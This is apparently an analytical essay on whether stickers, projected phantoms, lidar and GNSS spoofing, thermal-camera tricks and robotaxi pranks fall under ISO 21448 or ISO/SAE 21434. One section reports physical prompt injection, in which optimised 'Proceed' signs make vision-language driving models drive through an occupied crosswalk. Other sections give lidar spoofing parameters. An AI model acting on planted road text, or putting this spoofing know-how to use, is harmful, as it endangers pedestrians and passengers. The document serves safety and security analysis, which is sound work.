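Under ISO 21448, the missed stop sign is evidence of a functional insufficiency. The safety team therefore has reason to consider the memory result, even if it excludes the sticker as a cybersecurity threat. Remembering a sign is sensible when a lorry briefly blocks the view, but it also makes false signs more effective. For the SIB method, the estimated success rate on the targeted model is 87.6% for a false sign and 45.1% for hiding a real one. A team that considered only natural causes could accept this trade-off unknowingly.

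Under ISO/SAE 21434, the results are relevant to whether the weakness is exploitable. The maker of the car on which two patterns worked reliably would struggle to deny that a deliberate action works, so it could argue only that the action compromises no cybersecurity property. The other three manufacturers could cite the failed patterns as a reason not to treat the weakness as a vulnerability. That evidence would be weak, since an attacker is not limited to three published methods. The researchers treated the problem as a security issue and reported their results to all four manufacturers as a vulnerability disclosure.

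### Projected and briefly displayed images

A group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel has studied *phantoms*, which are images without depth that a driver-assistance system treats as real objects. Unlike stickers, they don't need to be attached to anything. A phantom counts as a scene deception because the light falls on a wall or road, or comes from a screen, and the camera records it correctly.

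The group first tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera system that warns the driver but does not control the car. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* describes a test in which a Renault fitted with the device drove at about 25 km/h while a projector showed a traffic sign on a white screen. In a later demonstration, a drone projected a sign onto a building, and the speed limit the device displayed to the driver rose from 30 to 90 km/h. *Signs from above*, an Ars Technica article republished by Cyber@BGU, the university's cyber security centre, adds that the device ignored signs of the wrong shape but accepted signs of the wrong colour or size. Showing a sign for 100 milliseconds was enough. The trick worked more easily in the late afternoon and at night, but it often worked in fairly bright conditions too.

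Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) report that projected images made a Tesla Model X brake and steer into the lane of oncoming traffic. In the braking example that Paganini (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, reproduces from the researchers' website, the car slowed only from 18 to 14 mph for a projected person. The steering error is more worrying because the car followed projected lane lines across the yellow line.

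For the billboard test in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into nine consecutive frames of a fast-food advertisement, about half a second in total. When they played it on a 42-inch television on a campus road, a Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. According to Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a republished WIRED article, phantom images lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and images lasting an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye device. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) describes objects that appear for "a few milliseconds", which considerably understates these times. The researchers believed the method would also work on a highway billboard, but they did not test one.

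The Tesla's radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing to detect where the phantom was, but the car acted on the camera's input. The researchers suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for anything that might be a person. Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the self-driving company Cruise, told WIRED that lidar would have defeated the attack because it measures distance and doesn't register what a billboard displays. The researchers had not tested any car with lidar. Nassi replied that a car which ignores everything its other sensors fail to confirm "will probably have some accidents". Such a car would ignore phantoms, but it could also hit a real pedestrian whom the radar missed.

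The group proposed a detector called GhostBusters that uses only the camera. Four small neural networks separately assess a detected object's light, surface, depth and fit with its surroundings, and a further step combines their outputs. The detector caught 99.4% of phantoms and did not dismiss any real objects.

The second figure is more important for safety, because a false positive could make the car ignore a real pedestrian. If the detector judged 1,000 real objects correctly, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it dismisses fewer than about three in a thousand. Most cars will pass many thousands of real people and signs without ever encountering a phantom, so even an error rate of three in a thousand could cause more harm than the phantoms would.

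Phantoms fit ISO 21448 better than computed stickers do, because cars encounter them by accident. *EyeDAS* (2022) cites press reports that Tesla's Autopilot mistook a poster on a bus for a real pedestrian and that a billboard confused it. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows a Tesla display on which the moon appears as a yellow traffic light. Nobody in these cases seems to have meant to deceive a car. A safety team that knows of them can investigate pictures of people and signs as a triggering condition, and a remedy for the bus poster may also help against a deliberate phantom.

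Hacking a billboard to display the stop sign would clearly be a cyberattack, but on the billboard. ISO/SAE 21434 protects the vehicle's assets, so the hack does not by itself make the phantom an attack on the car. An attacker may not need to hack anything. In *bAdvertisement*, the researchers hid a traffic sign in a printed advertisement of the kind that buses carry, and the Mobileye device read it as genuine. The car's perception fails in the same way whether the sign is printed or shown on a hacked billboard.

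### What Mobileye and Tesla replied

Ars Technica discussed the drone demonstration with senior Mobileye executives on a conference call. It reported that the company insisted there was "no exploit here, no vulnerability, no flaw", but this is the reporter's summary and may not be the company's exact words. The company reasoned that the system had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it. The executives also considered this level of recognition sufficient for semi-autonomous vehicles, where other inputs such as satellite positioning would limit the effect of a false sign.

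The researchers agreed with part of this. In the answers that Paganini reproduces, they say that phantoms are "definitely not bugs" and do not result from insecure code. They attribute phantoms to "a fundamental flaw" in models that were not trained to tell real objects from fake ones. That is close to the definition of a functional insufficiency, which software can have even if it works as built. The company could also have argued that a bare speed-limit display may be outside ISO 21448, because the device only informs the driver and is therefore below Level 1.

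Tesla responded to the billboard experiment by telling the researchers in an email that Autopilot is "for use only with a fully attentive driver" who is ready to take over. Mirsky answered that people do not use it that way. Cyber@BGU's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, another republished Ars Technica article, has evidence for both positions. In the researchers' video, the car's owner braked and took control when it followed the false lane lines, as drivers are supposed to do. But in a 2019 survey, nearly half of the drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, and 6% thought it acceptable to nap.

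Under SOTIF, driver inattention is reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the safety analysis must still cover the phantom despite Tesla's instructions to drivers. Tesla wrote before ISO published the current edition of ISO 21448, and neither company was interpreting the definitions in today's standards.

After the tape experiment, both companies thanked McAfee but expressed no plans to change the cars already on the road. Mobileye said that its newer cameras handled such cases. It also told Beene (2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*) that the tested system was meant to assist a human driver, and that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone. This is a reasonable account of the remedy, but it also amounts to an admission that the camera's reading is not reliable enough by itself.

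### Written instructions

Some experimental driving systems use a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. In DriveLM, for example, the model receives images from six cameras, answers a series of questions about the scene, and then names an action such as braking. Such a model can process words that appear in the camera images, so a bystander can try to influence it with written text.

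*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several systems, including DriveLM. In the driving scenario, a car has stopped at a crosswalk while people cross, and the attacker wants the model to drive on. A sign reading "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and succeeded in another, although a human would read the same word in both. The researchers therefore automated the search for effective signs. A language model suggested short commands and learned from the failures, and an optimisation method then looked for the combination of wording and colours that worked on the most training images.

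They tested the resulting signs on images that the search had not used. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, DriveLM chose the attacker's action in 81.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With the smaller open model InternVL2.5, the rates were 51.3% with the sign and 33.1% without. Each InternVL2.5 figure has a spread of about 15 percentage points, so the effect of the sign is much less certain there. The 33.1% rate also means that the model often chose the dangerous action when there was no attack, so a safety team would have to reject it before any security review.

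Burbano and colleagues also put printed signs in front of a small robot vehicle and report success rates of at least 87%. They did not test a production car, and both models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. The researchers attribute the higher success with GPT-4o to its better reading of text, so better models are not necessarily safer in this respect.

Distance limits these attacks in practice. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested written commands at one to five metres and found that success fell as the text became smaller in the image. Blur from driving over rough ground also made the text harder to read. A car at 30 mph covers five metres in less than 0.4 seconds, so an attacker would need much larger text for a moving car than for a slow robot, and the stationary car at the crosswalk is an easier target than a moving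 one.

A developer cannot solve the problem by making the model ignore text. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model shown edited street scenes turned right because of an advertisement. The same study found the opposite error, in which a model instructed to drive forward ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. The proposed defence adds a step that checks whether text is relevant and consistent with the rest of the scene.

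Both errors fit ISO 21448 well. The specification of such a system must define which words on the road a car should act on, and a gap in that definition is a functional insufficiency. An honest advertisement with directions to a restaurant could expose the gap.

The case for treating CHAI as a cybersecurity matter is also stronger than it is for a sticker. The Drive found CHAI more alarming than earlier tricks because reading words on the road is part of how the system makes decisions. The text reaches the same model that receives the operator's instructions and works as an instruction itself. A false command sent to the lamp switch over the car's internal network would be an attack under either reading of ISO/SAE 21434, and a false command on a placard looks similar. However, the attacker in the CHAI study never touches the vehicle or its electronics. UC Santa Cruz (2026), where most of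 the team works, describes the method as hijacking decisions "without hacking their software".

An engineer who accepts the narrow reading would struggle to name authenticity as the compromised property. The command came from somebody with no right to give it, but a "Road Closed" board carries no more proof of authority than a "Proceed" placard. The property worth protecting is the car's ability to follow the right text and ignore the rest, which only the broad reading covers.

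### Was anything compromised?

Mobileye's argument about the drone is the clearest statement of one side of the dispute. The camera recorded what was there, nobody entered the vehicle's electronics, and the software did what it was built to do. The same can be true of a stickered sign or a placard. This supports the conclusion that the image data kept its integrity, but not the broader conclusion that nothing is wrong. A company that uses this argument to keep scene deception out of its security process has a good reason to include scene deception in its SOTIF process.

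Others consider it an attack because they focus on the person who places the deceptive input. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, told Beene that an attacker doesn't need access to the system and that "you just have to access the world that we're in". McAfee calls its work "model hacking" for similar reasons. This view is persuasive because attackers select what works. The Ben-Gurion group wrote an algorithm to find the parts of a video frame where viewers would be least likely to notice a phantom, and Burbano and colleagues searched for the colours that made a command effective.

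Besides intent and a reliable effect, the security side has to identify a weakness in the vehicle that the act exploits. Suppose somebody replaces a stop sign with a genuine speed-limit sign. The act is deliberate and would mislead nearly every car, yet the cars would read the new sign correctly. If this counted as an attack on the vehicle, every false road sign would be a matter for automotive cybersecurity. The weakness is easy to identify for the computed sticker, because the sign still says "stop" and the software classifies it as something else. For the swapped sign, the only candidate is that the car relies on signs, as human drivers do.

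McAfee's tape is somewhere in between. McAfee described the work as "highly academic at this time", and Steve Povolny, who led the research group, told Beene that attackers were unlikely to use the trick before cars became truly autonomous. That low likelihood justifies a low risk rating, but it doesn't affect whether the tape is an attack.

### Would the same input fool a human?

Mobileye has appealed to human perception in two ways. In the call about the drone, it used "spoofing" only for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack, so it did not count a road sign that a drone projects onto a building. After the tape experiment, it said that the altered sign could fool human drivers too. Digital Trends reports that Intel, which owned Mobileye, therefore disputed that the tape was an adversarial attack.

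The two positions are compatible, but few inputs would count as attacks under both. People would have to miss the tampering yet read the sign correctly, as they might with a computed pattern that resembles dirt. One version of the drone test still comes close, because it shows a sign for only 100 milliseconds, which many people would not notice.

ISO/SAE 21434 defines attack paths and vulnerabilities without reference to human perception. A forged message to the brakes is an attack whether or not a person reading it would spot the forgery. Comparing what people and the car perceive still helps locate the error. If people read a sign correctly and the car doesn't, the software is at fault in the everyday sense, but if people misread it too, the problem may lie in the sign or in the decision to rely on signs alone.

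Nobody seems to have settled which case applies to the tape. Stumpf writes that the researchers looked for changes that would leave "35" easily legible to humans, and McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. Neither account includes a test of which number drivers read.

Critics doubted that Mobileye's reply mattered. Mind Matters' *McAfee* (2020) accepts for the sake of argument that a person might read 85, but asks whether that person would drive at 85 mph on a road with driveways and junctions. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* makes the same point with a genuine 85 mph sign on a busy city street, where nearly all drivers would at least suspect a mistake. These are opinion pieces without data on drivers, but the distinction between misreading a sign and acting on it is sound. A car that accepts any limit it reads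 lacks a plausibility check, and a SOTIF team can treat that as a gap in the specification however legible the sign was.

With driver assistance, the hazard is harder to control if the tape fools people as well. Mobileye and Tesla both responded to researchers by pointing to the human driver as the safeguard. A driver who correctly reads 35 can brake when the car speeds up, but one who also reads 85 has less reason to intervene. With a split-second phantom, the driver feels the car brake without having seen a cause, and the driver behind has no warning.

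When no human is supervising, the comparison with a human driver matters mainly for the acceptance criterion. If a developer promises that its car will be at least as safe as a human driver, a sign that would also mislead most people counts little against the car, while a sticker or phantom that misleads only the car counts fully.

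## Where do spoofed and jammed sensor signals belong?

Stickers and phantoms are disputed because the camera's data is accurate. Signal spoofing seems to avoid this dispute because the sensor's measurement is wrong. If somebody makes a lidar report a wall on an empty road, it seems easy to say which security property was compromised, and both readings of ISO/SAE 21434 should treat the act as an attack. However, another car's lidar can accidentally add false points to the same data, and ISO 21448 covers that case.

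### How a false signal corrupts a measurement

A lidar measures the time *t* between firing a pulse and receiving its echo, then calculates the distance as *ct*/2, because the light travels out and back at speed *c*. A flash that reaches the receiver 133 nanoseconds after the lidar fires therefore registers as a surface 20 metres away, wherever the flash came from.

In the simplest attack, the attacker records the lidar's pulse and sends it back. If the attacker is at distance *D*, the reply cannot arrive sooner than 2*D*/*c* after the lidar fires, so the false surface appears at the attacker's position or behind it. To make it appear closer, the attacker must send a pulse before the lidar's arrives, which requires predicting when the lidar will fire. Hiding a real object takes less precision. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses stronger than the real echoes, so the object's points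 scatter to random distances and the software no longer recognises a shape.

Radar measures distance and speed from the echoes of radio waves, and a strong transmitter on the same frequencies can mask those echoes with noise. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals. These signals are very weak at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them with false timing (spoofing). The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a spoofing device that worked on commercial civilian receivers, and another attack that makes a self-driving vehicle leave its route.

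Spoofing damages the integrity of a measurement, and jamming damages its availability. In *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, produced for a French research project, Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues list the properties each kind of vehicle data needs. Satellite time and position need availability and integrity, but sensor data needs only integrity. A team that copied this list would have trouble classifying a jammed radar that reports nothing, unless it argued that missing objects make the data incomplete and so damage its integrity.

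A strict defender of the narrow reading could object even to counting lidar spoofing as a cybersecurity attack, because nobody altered the data after the lidar produced it and the lidar correctly timed a real flash of light. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) notes that spoofing requires no contact with the sensor and doesn't interfere with how the car processes or transmits the digital measurement. But the lidar's output is a distance, and that distance was false from the start.

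Authenticity also fits better here than it did for road signs, because a lidar works on the assumption that the light it receives came from its own laser. Some newer models test this assumption with *pulse fingerprinting*, so a false pulse that passes the test is a forgery in a fairly strict sense.

### Lidar spoofing at driving speed

Until recently, a manufacturer could reasonably doubt that these attacks worked on a moving car, because most experiments used stationary sensors a few metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in February 2025, removed much of that doubt. Their device uses an infrared camera to find the lidar by the laser light it constantly emits, and a motor to keep two attack lasers pointed at it. The device cost about $2,300. The team also used a laptop, power supplies and a $6,700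 signal generator, though it expects parts costing a few hundred dollars could replace the generator.

On a private road, a human drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The attack device tracked the car from 110 metres away, and the team measured the results over the last 70 metres. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. A car that first detected a person in its lane at 20 metres and needed half a second to respond would travel more than 8 metres before it began to brake, and would hit the person.

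This test shows only what the lidar software missed. To see how a self-driving vehicle would respond, the team used a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at much lower speeds. It stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h during the attack. In another run at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The researchers think similar results are very likely at higher speeds, but they could not test this at their site.

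Other sensors could prevent a false measurement from causing a crash. According to a 2025 survey of sensor attacks, hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the lidar outweighs the other sensors when the car combines their data and the car keeps missing the object at close range. (This survey is also titled *SoK* but is separate from the earlier survey of camera pipelines.) *SLAMSpoof* (2025), which uses false lidar signals to distort a vehicle's estimate of its own position and push it out of its lane, assumes that the vehicle locates itself by lidar alone.

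An attacker can also disturb a lidar without a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used an antenna to send radio energy into the sensor's circuits and hid objects with a success rate above 80%. The antenna had to be within 4 metres, and the target vehicle moved at less than 10 km/h. In one set-up the attacker tailgated the target, which would be hard to do unnoticed for long. These limits make the laser attack the more practical threat on an open road.

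### Protection designed for accidents

Most of the errors that spoofing and jamming cause can also happen by accident. Lidars on other cars add stray points, an effect known as crosstalk. Radar waves that bounce off a barrier return late and produce ghost targets, and a tunnel blocks satellite reception as completely as a jammer does. In its table of causes, ISO assigns those arising from the vehicle's surroundings to ISO 21448 and other standards, including ones on electromagnetic interference.

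Lidar makers introduced pulse fingerprinting to deal with crosstalk, not attackers. According to Sato and colleagues, a lidar with this feature appears to fire pulses in pairs and to vary the interval between the two. It accepts an echo only if the interval matches, within a tolerance *T*<sub>α</sub>. If an attacker sends pulses at a regular interval *T*<sub>A</sub>, the chance of a match is roughly

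min(1, *T*<sub>α</sub>/*T*<sub>A</sub>).

The team estimates a tolerance of 42 nanoseconds for the Hesai XT32, a commercial model. At a million pulses per second, the pulses are 1,000 nanoseconds apart, so about 4% of attempts would match. At 24 million pulses per second, the interval is 42 nanoseconds, and nearly every attempt should match. In a stationary test at that rate, the attack removed 96% of the points in the targeted area.

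A laser that fires so fast normally overheats and loses power. The team avoided this by firing only while the lidar was scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser was off about 97% of the time.

The same formula shows why fingerprinting can satisfy a safety engineer and still fail a security review. A neighbouring lidar's beam typically sweeps past about ten times a second, and its pulses match the expected interval only by chance. An attacker aims continuously and chooses *T*<sub>A</sub>, whereas a motorway test, even in heavy lidar traffic, would never produce 24 million well-aimed pulses per second.

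The driving tests on a second model with fingerprinting, the Hesai AT128, were less conclusive. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in every measurement beyond 40 metres, but in only half between 20 and 30 metres. In that closer range, the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack, so the result there is weak evidence of the attack's effect. The low detection rate should still concern the safety team because it suggests a functional insufficiency.

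Sato and colleagues urge manufacturers to strengthen fingerprinting until it works as a security feature, but they warn that doubling the number of pulses would double the laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and that using more power for authentication would shorten the lidar's range. A security improvement could therefore create a new functional insufficiency, so the safety and security teams would have to agree on the design.

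Interference standards have a similar limit. A lidar's internal circuits can pick up the attack signals described in *PhantomLiDAR* "even with strict electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) testing". These tests use prescribed disturbances, but an attacker can search for the signal to which a particular circuit responds.

### One ghost obstacle with two causes

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 60 km/h in a clear lane when its lidar falsely detects a wall 20 metres ahead. The car brakes hard, and the vehicle behind may hit it. The false points could have come from an oncoming car's lidar, or someone at the roadside could have injected them. In this example, the data is identical in both cases.

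Assuming identical points is somewhat artificial, because crosstalk usually looks like noise rather than a neat wall. Sato and colleagues did inject about 1,000 points in front of a car at this speed and distance, but they needed an older lidar with a predictable scan pattern, because newer models vary the timing of their pulses. Keeping the points identical still shows which parts of the analysis depend only on the cause.

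A false measurement has the same consequences whatever caused it. The software detects the same obstacle, the car brakes in the same way, the harm is as severe, and the driver behind has the same chance of avoiding it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the effects of errors without specifying a sensor or a cause. The test inserts errors at the point where the perception system passes its results to the software that controls the car. The researchers ran 18,356 simulations of self-driving cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with errors. Phantom objects, missed objects and delayed perception each significantly raised the odds of a collision. Simulations of one type of junction cannot show how dangerous sudden braking is on an open road, but safety and security teams could share this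 kind of test.

The analysis differs in these respects:

| | Neighbouring lidar | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| The lidar's inability to recognise its own echo | Functional insufficiency | Vulnerability |
| The arrival of the foreign pulses | Triggering condition | Part of an attack path |
| Estimate of likelihood | How often lidars meet and their pulses coincide | How hard the attack is to carry out |
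| Evidence for a remedy | Many encounters without a ghost | Failed attempts by people who know the remedy |
| Reason to repeat the analysis | More cars on the road have lidar | Somebody finds a new technique |

A remedy can work well against accidental crosstalk but poorly against an attack. Suppose the car brakes only if the wall appears in three consecutive scans. If crosstalk produces a false wall in 1% of scans and the scans are independent, the probability that all three contain one is 0.01³, or one in a million. An attacker who succeeds in 95% of scans still makes the car brake about 86% of the time. Independence is an optimistic assumption even for crosstalk, because two cars driving side by side may keep interfering with each other.

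The manufacturer also can't tell from the data which column applies. Flooding a lidar with pulses leaves a distinctive random pattern that software could detect, but a well-made ghost wall resembles a real one. If a customer reports that the car braked for no apparent reason, the manufacturer may have to open both SOTIF and security investigations before it knows the cause.

Even so, this case is easier to assign than the sticker. The safety team has to deal with the lidar's weakness because ordinary traffic can expose it. The security team has to deal with it because a person can exploit it and, unlike a computed sticker, the attack clearly compromises the data's integrity. Once fingerprinting has eliminated the accidental ghosts, only the security team still has a reason to work on an attack at 24 million pulses per second, because it has no natural counterpart.

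### When the root cause is a person

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort camera, lidar and radar problems by root cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which are combinations of the other types. They use "fault" more broadly than ISO 26262 does. They assign environmental faults to ISO 21448 and most hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262.

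Interference shows how the rule works. Crosstalk from another lidar or radar is an environmental fault, which falls under ISO 21448. A failure in a radar's interference-suppression software is a software fault, which falls under ISO 26262. A ghost target on the radar may look the same in both cases, but the distinction is useful because the first may require a better radar design, while the second requires software that works as specified.

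The classification has no category for attacks, and its mapping leaves out ISO/SAE 21434. Environmental faults are "external phenomena" that interfere with how a signal travels or how the sensor acquires it. Taken literally, this includes an attacker's laser beam, so the attack would fall under ISO 21448, together with fog and crosstalk. But "root cause" doesn't determine which cause in the chain to classify. An engineer could instead choose the person holding the laser, which leads to ISO/SAE 21434, or the lidar's acceptance of foreign pulses, which is a functional insufficiency and leads back to ISO 21448.

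Possenti and colleagues do not always trace causes equally far. They list camera pixels that an external laser has burned out as a hardware fault, even though the cause is outside the camera. This classification is sensible for a mechanic, who has to replace the part either way, but it would be a poor way to decide who should have prevented the damage, particularly if somebody aimed the laser on purpose. The researchers call their mapping indicative and accept that some problems may fall under either standard.

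An attack path requires deliberate actions, so the rule has to depend on a person's intent. Adding "a person" as a sixth category wouldn't be enough, because somebody also switched on the neighbouring car whose lidar caused the crosstalk, and nobody would call that driver an attacker.

A lorry driver might carry a satellite-navigation jammer so that the employer cannot track the lorry, and cause a self-driving car in the next lane to lose its position. The driver jammed the signals deliberately but did not mean to affect the car, and may not have noticed it. This is an attack if an attack path only needs actions that have the effect of realising a threat scenario, but not if the actions must have that purpose. The standard's wording on Vicky's Page, "deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", suggests that they must.

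Whether jamming counts as a safety or a cybersecurity problem makes little difference, because the safety team already has to plan for lost reception in tunnels. Spoofing is harder to handle because a receiver can detect a lost signal but may report a false position with no sign of error.

### Thermal cameras

Some vehicles use thermal cameras to detect people by their body heat at night. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) reviews attacks on these cameras and groups them as threats to "thermal perception integrity", although they work at different points. In one attack, a board of light bulbs costing about $5 reduced a pedestrian detector's average precision by 34.5% on recorded video. The bulbs are warm and the camera measures their heat correctly, so this is a scene deception. Under the narrow reading, it would be excluded for the same reason as the sticker.

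Another attack exploits the corrections that thermal cameras make to even out differences between pixels and make faint contrasts visible. A well-placed heat source can make these corrections exaggerate or suppress apparent temperatures, so the measurement is wrong even though the heat is real. Aaryan and Zhou report real-world tests in which up to 100% of pedestrians went undetected and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded 91% of the time. An ordinary hot object in the wrong place might confuse the same corrections, so a safety team should test them whether or not the security team accepts the attack.

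Comparing the thermal image with an ordinary camera image helps less at night than by day. In the dark, a car may have good reason to trust the thermal camera even when the ordinary camera shows nothing, and an attacker can exploit that.

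## Are pranks and protests foreseeable misuse or attacks?

Lidar spoofing takes special equipment and skill, but people have stopped driverless taxis with just a traffic cone or a printed T-shirt. These people act deliberately, as attackers do, but their tricks are so easy and so widely seen online that a manufacturer can hardly call them unforeseeable. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

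### Cones on robotaxis

In 2023, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis owned by Waymo and Cruise. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR story, describes how one car's side lights flashed orange and it stopped moving. The group did this dozens of times in a few months. Mission Local followed four members on 8 July, their fourth such night in a week, as they cycled around with cones and targeted three cars. KION reports that the cars stayed stuck until a technician reset them.

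The group was protesting against a plan to let both companies carry passengers at all hours, which the California Public Utilities Commission approved that August by three votes to one. Its members told KION that they disabled only empty cars, so that nobody would get hurt. In a statement to The Drive, quoted in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, Waymo called the practice "vandalism", said it would notify the police, and said the activists misunderstood how its cars work. But neither company answered when NPR asked why a cone disables the cars.

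The cone may block a sensor, or the software may be designed to stop the car when it cannot interpret the object. ISO 21448 covers both cases, since ISO lists failures to perceive the surroundings and unexpected behaviour of a decision-making algorithm among the causes of hazards. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Irvine, favours the second explanation, telling NPR that ordinary objects near the road can make self-driving software halt or swerve because its programmers made it overly conservative. Wan's research used open-source data, so the findings may not apply to Waymo or Cruise.

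Cones were used against driverless taxis again in 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who has been stopping Waymo's taxis since the company launched there that September. He parks a Toyota Corolla in front of a taxi, then sets out cones around it and throws eggs at it. Waymo counts at least 30 such episodes, and one of its investigators reported seven of them to the police. According to the police report, quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), the cones were there "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". Cleaning cost the company about $2,000. Prosecutors declined to bring charges because the eggs had done no damage, but they are still looking for a legal way to stop him.

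The Denver taxis may not have made any error of perception. The cones were real, and so was the Corolla.

### A shirt, a wall and fifty bookings

In 2024, Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, stopped several Waymo cars by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. In the first video he stepped out from behind parked cars, so the taxi may have yielded to him as a pedestrian. Carscoops reports that he tried again from the sidewalk and the car still stopped. According to CarExpert, it drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Hiding the shirt is the more informative test because it removed only the sign.

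In March 2025, the YouTuber and former NASA engineer Mark Rober tested a Tesla Model Y against a wall with a picture of the road ahead on it. With Autopilot on, the car hit the wall at 40 mph, while a Lexus with lidar stopped in time, according to 98.7 The River's *SELF-DRIVING TESLA CRASHES INTO WALL PAINTED TO LOOK LIKE A ROAD* (2025). Rivard (2025) notes in *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* that Autopilot is at best a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise, and that it avoided a pedestrian dummy in simpler tests. Tangermann reports in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* that Tesla's fans disputed whether the test was fair.

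The other tests in the video matter more to a safety team than the wall test. The OECD's incident database entry *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) records that the Tesla also failed to detect obstacles in fog and heavy rain, which clearly fall under ISO 21448.

KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025) describes the last case, a prank in which 50 customers ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street and did not get in. The cars left after about ten minutes, and each participant paid a $5 no-show fee. Waymo then stopped offering rides within two blocks of the street until the next morning.

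### Four questions

The table applies four questions to each case. Under the "broad reading" of ISO/SAE 21434 in the last column, perception loses its integrity whenever somebody causes it to be wrong.

| Case | User or other road participant? | Predictable? | Harm intended? | Vulnerability exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone on the hood, San Francisco, 2023 | Other participant | Yes, once the first videos had spread | No, by the group's account | Unclear, because the operators did not explain why the cars stop |
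| Stop-sign T-shirt, Arizona, 2024 | Other participant | Yes, since people wear all kinds of printed shirts | Apparently not | Only on the broad reading |
| Painted wall, 2025 | Both, since the tester arranged the wall and the drive | Not this wall, but perhaps a realistic mural | No | Only on the broad reading |
| Bookings to a dead end, San Francisco, 2025 | Users | Yes, as with any service that people can order and not use | No | No sign of one in the car's perception |
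| Cones and eggs, Denver, 2026 | Other participant | Yes, after 2023 | Nuisance, but apparently not injury | Doubtful, because the obstacles were real |

ISO's definition of misuse excludes use "with the intention to cause harm", so whether it excludes a protest depends on what "harm" covers. If harm means injury, which is the main concern of a safety standard, a protester who first checks that the taxi is empty does not intend any. If it includes lost fares and cleaning bills, nearly every protest against a company's cars is meant to cause harm.

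The narrower meaning is more plausible, but awkwardly, it can exclude the more dangerous of two similar acts. Putting a cone on an empty taxi as a protest could be misuse under ISO 21448, but putting one on an occupied taxi to trap the passenger could not. The software responds in the same way to both, though only the second act puts somebody in danger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports a case in which vandals attacked a Waymo and left its passenger helpless inside.

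Questions about vulnerability are also easy to answer wrongly, because journalists and databases use the word loosely. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), another entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the shirt as "revealing a vulnerability". Whether it reveals one under ISO/SAE 21434 depends on the same dispute over integrity as with computed stickers. Unlike a computed sticker, the shirt can be designed without an algorithm, and a car can encounter one by chance.

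### Can a bystander violate the intended use?

The exclusion of feature abuse in ISO 21448 depends on someone violating "the system's intended use". Someone who books a taxi and leaves it waiting is using the system, so the phrase at least makes sense for the dead-end prank. It is harder to apply to a cyclist with a cone, who has not booked a ride.

ISO 21448 does not define "intended use". A late draft, whose scope appears in GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles*, gave one example of feature abuse, a substitute hand that fools the hands-on sensor. Only somebody in the driver's seat has a reason to do that. The published definition of misuse also suggests that misuse is something a vehicle's user does, because it begins with "usage" that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend.

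However, ISO's table of hazard causes includes misuse "by other road participants". If a pedestrian can misuse a car without being in it, "use" must include making the car react. In that sense, a bystander can presumably violate the intended use as well. Taxis stop for cones to avoid driving into roadworks, so a protester who uses a cone to disable one clearly violates the purpose of this behaviour. Coning would then be feature abuse and out of scope.

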